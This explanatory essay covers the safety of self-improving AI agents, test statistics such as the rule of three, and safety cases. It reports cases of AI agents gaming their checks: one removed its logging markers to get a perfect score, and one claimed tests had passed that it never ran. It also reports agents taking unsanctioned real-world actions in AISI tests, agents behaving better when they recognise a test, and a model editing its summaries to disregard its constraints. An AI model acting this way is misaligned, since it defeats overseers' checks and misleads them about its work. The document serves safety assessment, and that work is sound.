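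The archive also protected the system from its own mistakes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026), a later analysis of the public logs, found that only 49% of the self-modification attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent. If each failed attempt had ruined the only copy, the agent would have had about a 3% chance of surviving five edits. Because each parent edited a copy of itself, a failed attempt wasted only the time it took.

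Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran everything in a sandbox with time limits, restricted edits to the agent's own Python code, and monitored the changes. They also kept the agents from altering the archive or the rule for picking parents, though mainly to save computing power. They found no harmful behaviour in these runs, but warn that changes chosen only for their benchmark scores might introduce vulnerabilities.

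### An agent that defeated its check

In a separate run, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the system work on a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score from 0 to 2.

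One agent reached a perfect score of 2 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checker found none, but the fault was still there. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Selecting by score alone would have favored the agent that cheated, and people discovered the cheating only by reading the code.

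The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that agents cheated more often when the functions were visible. Hiding the functions wasn't enough, because the checker relied on a log that the agent's own code wrote. If a check counts the errors in a maintenance agent's log, the agent could defeat it in the same way, by logging fewer errors. It would be safer to have the operating system record what the agent does.

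### Whether an agent fixes the fault it sees

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores may have risen because the agents fixed faults that showed up in their logs, or because they made more or less random changes, some of which happened to help. Rong He found a way to test this. The system picks one of the parent's failed coding tasks at random and shows it to the model, so if seeing a failure shapes the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

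Over 145 edits, the children solved the task shown in 12 cases (8.3%), a lower rate than the 11.6% for the parent's other failures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so showing the task may still help slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely.

A typical edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. Rong He then simulated edits that had no effect on average, using the system's own selection rules. In the median simulation, the best agent scored 51%, against 50% in the real run. Selection among random changes is therefore enough to produce the rise, though the simulation doesn't prove that it did. Rong He also found no evidence for Zhang, Hu and colleagues' assumption that better agents would make better edits.

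In a controlled experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong and the correct answer. This time the feedback did direct the change, since the revised versions solved that question 52% of the time and the other failed questions 27%. But across all 180 questions, each revision fixed about 10 wrong answers and broke about 44 correct ones, so the overall score fell by an average of 19 percentage points.

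More than half of the broken answers failed on form, such as by being too long or in the wrong format. Most of the revisions had rewritten the line of instructions that controlled the form of the answers. In a second experiment, the model could not edit that line, and revising similar instructions lowered the score by at most one point on average. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

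Rong He also planted a bad rule requiring the agent to write numbers in words, so it answered "five" when the answer key had "5". In 12 cases the agent saw one of these failures and revised its instructions. In six of them, it concluded that it had not followed the rule, when following the rule had caused the error. None of the revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

The study is a single-author preprint. Its experiments use models with about 4 billion parameters, and the logs come from one system that ran on models from 2024. Even so, an operator who shows the maintenance agent a report of its lost login shouldn't assume that the next version will avoid the same mistake. Somebody has to test for that mistake again and check that everything that worked before still works.

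### How later versions inherit a fault

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improvement in evolutionary terms. Suppose two coding agents each find a way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record of it. The other gets a high score for the task, saves the trick as a reusable skill and applies it in later jobs. A model trained on records of those jobs may learn the trick too, and deleting the original record would then no longer remove the fault.

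A fault can arise this way even without an attacker, because agents often save what worked but not the conditions that made it safe. The maintenance agent might delete a folder of reports on a day when there is a copy elsewhere, and then note only that the folder is safe to delete. A change to the improvement procedure has wider effects. If the agent weakens its rule for which skills to save, every skill it saves afterwards may be affected.

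Gong, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies they cite demonstrate a single failure and don't show that risks accumulate as a system improves itself. Shao and colleagues studied agents that changed their models, memories, tools or workflows, and did measure a loss of safety. They call such harmful changes "misevolution". One coding agent refused about 99% of harmful requests at first, but only about 54% after it had built up a memory of its own past work. This comparison doesn't show how many versions a fault lasts or what it takes to remove it.

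### Why unsafe versions keep running

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tracked faults across many versions of a small program that must check permission before actions such as writing a file or using a tool. The first version is correct. In each round, the same, unchanged language model writes two new versions, usually with instructions to make the program use fewer resources, and a selection rule determines which version runs next.

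The test environment itself records every action, so a program can't hide an unauthorised action by leaving it out of its output. To count as fully correct, a program also has to complete all the work it has permission to do, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

A sensible improvement can become unsafe when the rules change. A full permission check takes 12 units, while checking whether the user's access token has changed takes 1. Ten requests use 120 units with full checks, but only about 21 if the program saves the first answer and then checks only the token. This shortcut passed every test. The researchers then let somebody higher up withdraw a permission without changing the token, so a program with the shortcut kept acting without permission. Under changes of this kind, 22 of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited were unsafe. The original program, which makes a full check every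 time, was still correct.

Tests could now detect the fault, but it sometimes remained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs. Both store each version in an archive with the score it earned when it was new. In 22 of 48 runs, selection by these old scores kept choosing an unsafe program through round 100, even though each of those archives contained a correct one. In one run, the unsafe program dated from round 3, and correct ones had been available since rounds 9 and 13.

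When the researchers updated the stored scores, the system switched to a correct program before the model wrote any new code. The table compares 48 runs with and without the update after 60 rounds. It includes results on combinations of events that were new to both the model and the selection rule.

| Scores used for selection | Unsafe | Fully correct | Unsafe on new combinations | Fully correct on new combinations |
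|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Updated scores | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

When no new version passes the tests, keeping the current one can also preserve an unsafe program, because the current version may have failed them too. This happened in 14 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original made all 14 safe.

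Which version the model edits also matters. Three weaker models tried to repair 42 unsafe programs. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty version, compared with one when they edited the original. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all of the programs either way, but some stayed faulty for a round or more first. Running the original during the repair avoided running a faulty program in the meantime.

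The original is a good fallback only while it remains correct. In another test, a rule change made every stored version wrong, including the original. The safe response was to pause until a new version passed, which took one round in 23 of 24 runs and two rounds in the other.

The main experiment measured the drawbacks of such precautions. Each row of the table covers 288 runs of 12 rounds each. "Partial tests at first" means that the full set of tests applied to the programs only from round 4.

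| Method | Fully correct at the end | Saving in running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the latest version, partial tests at first | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original, partial tests at first | 269 | 47.9% |
| Edit the latest version, full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |
| Return to a stored version that passes the current tests | 288 | 43.5% |

Some of the larger saving in the first row came from skipping necessary checks. On the task that involved a user's consent, 60 of 61 switches from safe to unsafe behaviour came with a drop in cost. The savings exclude the cost of testing, which exceeded them when each version did only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including full tests was 37% below that of the original program.

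This study is also a preprint, and its tasks are small and artificial. The researchers assume the tests are right, and the model doing the editing never changes. The 22 persistent failures all came from GPT-5.6 Sol, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar failures on another task. In simulated airline and shop conversations, the researchers found no evidence that self-editing made unauthorised actions more frequent. The experiments therefore show how an unsafe version can stay in use, but not how often this will happen elsewhere.

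The maintenance agent could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it learns that the server backs up a certain folder every night, so it stops checking for a copy before it deletes files there. The new version passes its tests in March, but in April a colleague takes the folder off the backup list. The March result no longer shows that the agent deletes files safely. The operator should retest the agent, and any older version kept as a fallback, whenever the server changes.

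### What a benchmark score leaves unchecked

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also inspected how other systems, including STOP and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), choose between versions. Their rules differ in detail, but all depend mainly on how well a version does its tasks.

| System | What it changes | Which versions it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Working agents with high scores and few children |
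| OpenEvolve | A program for a given task | High stored scores, with some allowance for variety |
| STOP | The program that improves code | Those that prove more useful on its tasks |
| SICA | Its own code | The latest version whose score is close to the best |

Developers prefer tasks that a computer can check, for example with software tests or an answer key. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts 45 self-improving systems, of which 31 use such tasks to steer their improvement. These tasks make progress easy to measure, but a coding test normally checks only whether the finished code works. Reading a password file along the way doesn't change an agent's score, and neither does breaking its own stop command if no task uses that command.

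The scores are often weak evidence even of improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the system on tasks that weren't used to select it, and only 22% reran the whole process at least twice and checked the results. Of 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, four compared the old and new methods from the same starting point with the same budget. In a robotics study the paper cites, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

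The selection rule should compare scores only among versions that pass every safety test under the server's current conditions. If the safety tests were just added to the benchmark, a version could fail them and make up the lost points on other tasks. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks test safety. A version that fails all five but solves ten more of the others scores five points higher than one that passes all five, so it would be selected.

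Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried such a veto in 72 runs. The veto raised the average number of tests per run by 23%, from 439 to about 541, and reduced the number of unsafe final programs from 22 to none. Two of the 72 programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events.

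## Testing the design and stating the risk that remains

An agent can pass every safety test and still have a fault that shows up once in 50,000 commands. Suppose the maintenance agent has run 30,000 commands on test servers without damaging itself. To decide whether it may work on the real server, an assessor needs to know how large the risk could still be, given that record.

### The rule of three

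Let *p* be the probability that a command damages the agent. Assume for now that *p* is the same for every command and that no command affects the next. The agent then gets through *n* commands undamaged with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By the usual convention, the assessor rejects any *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest *p* still allowed satisfies

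(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This result is called the rule of three, and 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the risk. The 30,000 commands without a failure therefore support a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. The true risk may be far lower, or zero, but we can't establish that from the record. One failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 4.74/*n*, or 1 in 6,300.

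A bound of 1 in 10,000 sounds reassuring until the agent has a lot of work to do:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the risk per action | Accidents it allows in a million actions, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically certain |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically certain |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

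One maintenance agent running 100 commands a day would take 27 years to run a million, but a thousand such agents would take ten days. A hundred accidents may be tolerable if each takes a minute to repair. The operator needs better evidence than 30,000 trials can provide if an accident could mean losing an encryption key.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

The requirements for aircraft software are stricter still. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

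Engineers had hoped to save time with a "reliability growth model," which takes the trend of failures becoming rarer as testers find and repair faults and extends it to the final version. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

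They allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. The maintenance agent has some of this advantage. Suppose the operator will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the agent in a year of 36,500 commands. The risk per command must then be at most 1 in 36.5 million, and showing this takes about 110 million trials without a loss. At a minute per command, a thousand test servers would need 76 days. This would be expensive but possible, provided the agent stays the same throughout and a program can check every result.

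Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

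Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. An agent might try to delete its own program once in 1,000 commands, and a filter might miss one such deletion in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a deletion gets through once in a million commands. But if the filter is a language model that trusts folder names as much as the agent does, it will tend to miss the deletions that the agent attempts, and the real figure could be close to 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli object in the same way to assuming independence among programs that engineers write separately as backups for one another. No experiment can confirm independence at such low rates, because the joint failures are too rare to observe.

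### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Language models give testers one more source of information, because the same input can produce different outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures that their tests never produced. For each test prompt they estimate an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many outputs or, when looking for one particular text, by reading off the probability the model assigns to it. They then:

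1. convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*
2. take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high
3. extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose a tester has tried the maintenance agent many times in each of 1,000 situations. In the riskiest situation of a typical hundred, the agent deletes its own program with probability 10⁻⁶. In the riskiest of the whole thousand, the probability is 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has therefore fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, with a tenfold increase in situations. If the straight-line trend holds, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase. The forecast probability is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 situations, and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A tester who had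 run each of the 1,000 situations only once would almost certainly have seen no deletions.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so if that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Those were presumably cases where the probabilities were tiny. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

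They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they warn that a model may act differently without a list of options. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly estimates the risk of each query and uses the same branch of statistics to forecast the highest risk among many unseen queries.

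This is probably the best available way to improve on the limit set by the rule of three, but it doesn't improve on it by much. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, all of the same kind as the test prompts. For an agent, estimating each elicitation probability may also take thousands of complete runs on a test server.

### Ten runs out of 122

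In July 2026, while testing AI agents on simulated networks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some had taken actions outside the test, directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). AISI found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

If the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the underlying rate *p* contains every value for which

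|10/122 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/122).

That gives a range of about 4.5% to 14.4%. But the 122 runs involved seven models, whose results differed widely. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so the other nine runs in which these actions occurred must have been Mythos 5 runs.

| Agent | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% range |
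|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | up to about 7% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The 8.2% pools runs from different agents, so it depends on how often AISI ran each one. It would have been about 21% if every run had used Mythos 5. The five models with a clean record averaged fewer than nine runs each, and even nine clean runs of one model only support an upper bound of 28% on its rate.

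AISI had also created conditions that ordinary users don't have. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look unsolvable within the agent's scope. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI therefore declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The figure can't be used for the maintenance agent, and it also covers only harm to others, not damage that agents do to themselves.

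### What breaks the arithmetic

The runs were not independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so misbehaviour in one run made it more likely in later runs. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the ranges in the table show.

Trials can depend on one another even when the agents never communicate. Suppose the maintenance agent's 30,000 test commands ran on only 30 differently configured servers, and whether it destroys itself depends only on the configuration. The commands then amount to only 30 independent trials, and up to 10% of other servers could still be fatal to the agent.

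Conditions that never came up in testing can account for most of the remaining risk. If one command in 100 on the real server runs in such conditions, such as a full disk, the clean record sets no limit on the risk of those commands. The overall risk could then be just over 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

A record can also look clean because the checks missed failures. If the checks catch only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 1 in 5,000. AISI discovered its incident afterwards, through general security monitoring, and is now reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

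An agent may also recognise a test and behave better during it. If it recognised 27,000 of the 30,000 trials as tests, a cautious assessor would count only the other 3,000, which support a bound of 1 in 1,000. Deciding which trials to count is hard because nobody can read an agent's beliefs directly. AISI still can't say when its agents understood that they were affecting the real world. A builder can make tests harder to recognise by replaying situations from the real server's logs.

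Self-modification is harder to correct for. Butler and Finelli treat a program after each repair as a new program with its own failure rate, and the same reasoning applies to an agent that rewrites its deletion rule. If the maintenance agent changes itself after every 1,000 commands, no version will have a long enough record to support a bound on its failure rate below 1 in 333. An agent can also change its behavior without changing its code. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that edited the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this.

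Evidence about the agent's old version still applies to anything the change can't affect. Tests of the operating system's block on the encryption key therefore remain valid however often the agent rewrites itself.

### Safety cases

An assessor has to combine this kind of evidence with test results that cover only one version. The aviation and nuclear power industries do this with a safety case, a document that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends safety cases for the most capable AI systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define the term in much the same way and add that the argument must be defensible.

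The main claim for the maintenance agent might be that one named version is safe enough to clean up one server for 90 days. Smaller claims support it, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a rehearsal can support the claim that the operator can rebuild the agent within three hours. The assessor can then challenge a specific claim or its evidence. The rehearsal proves little if the copy used to rebuild the agent is on the disk that the agent cleans, since the agent could delete it.

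In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the complexity of new capabilities makes such cases harder to write for AI than for aircraft. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, monitoring runs live with the power to pause them automatically, and tracking whether models recognise tests. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model.

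The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the list a large improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that the list relies on enumerating risks, and wishes it included a rule that an attempt counts as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

He is right about attempts, and the rule of three shows why. Suppose the maintenance agent tried to delete its own program 30 times in 30,000 commands, and a filter blocked every attempt. A record of damage alone would be empty, which supports an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the risk per command. Counting the attempts leaves the bound about the same, since the agent tries once in 1,000 commands and 30 successful blocks show only that the filter misses at most one attempt in ten. But the assessor now knows that the agent's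 survival depends on the filter, and that weakening the filter could raise the risk tenfold.

The LessWrong discussion *should the ai safety community prioritize safety cases* raises a different objection, that people who set out to build an argument for safety may reason towards the answer they want. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by asking for written dissents and approval from senior leaders before a run. On a server, the dissent should come from somebody who would suffer from a failure, such as the owner of the database. In the same discussion, Joshua Clymer expects safety cases to help mostly by making the researchers who write them think more clearly. He says that writing one forces them to consider faults too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use.

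OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a further proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this, and without an outside assessor a company would be judging its own argument.

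### A statement of the remaining risk

Whoever accepts the remaining risk needs a summary short enough to read. In the example below, the test results are invented and the losses come from the maintenance agent's hazard list.

| Item | Entry for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 12, moving and deleting files on one server for 90 days, at most 100 commands a day. It starts each day with the notes it had during testing. |
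| The agent disables itself | No case in 30,000 test commands, so the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per command. Over 9,000 commands this allows 0.9 cases on average, each costing three hours' work. |
| The last copy of the encryption key is lost | The operating system blocks the agent's account from the key, and a second copy is off the server. The main remaining risk is that an administrator changes the permissions and the second copy proves unreadable. Nobody has a figure for this. |
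| Blocked attempts | 30 attempts by the agent to delete its own program, all stopped by the filter. |
| Assumptions | The test servers match the real one, failures are independent, the checks caught every failure, and the agent behaves the same when nobody is testing it. |
| Not covered | Harm to people outside the server, tools the agent writes after testing, and hazards nobody listed. |
| Detection and recovery | A second machine checks every five minutes that the agent's start-up program exists. The operator has rehearsed rebuilding the agent from a copy stored elsewhere. |
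| Expires | After 90 days, after the first unexplained failure, or after any change to the agent's model, code, instructions or permissions, to the filter, or to the server's backups. |
| Accepted by | The owner of the server, who would bear the loss. |

The bound on the first loss is weak, because the agent could still have up to a 59% chance of disabling itself at least once in the 90 days. The owner can reasonably accept this risk, since the expected loss is at most 2.7 hours of work. Before signing, the owner should ask to see the second copy of the key decrypt a backup.
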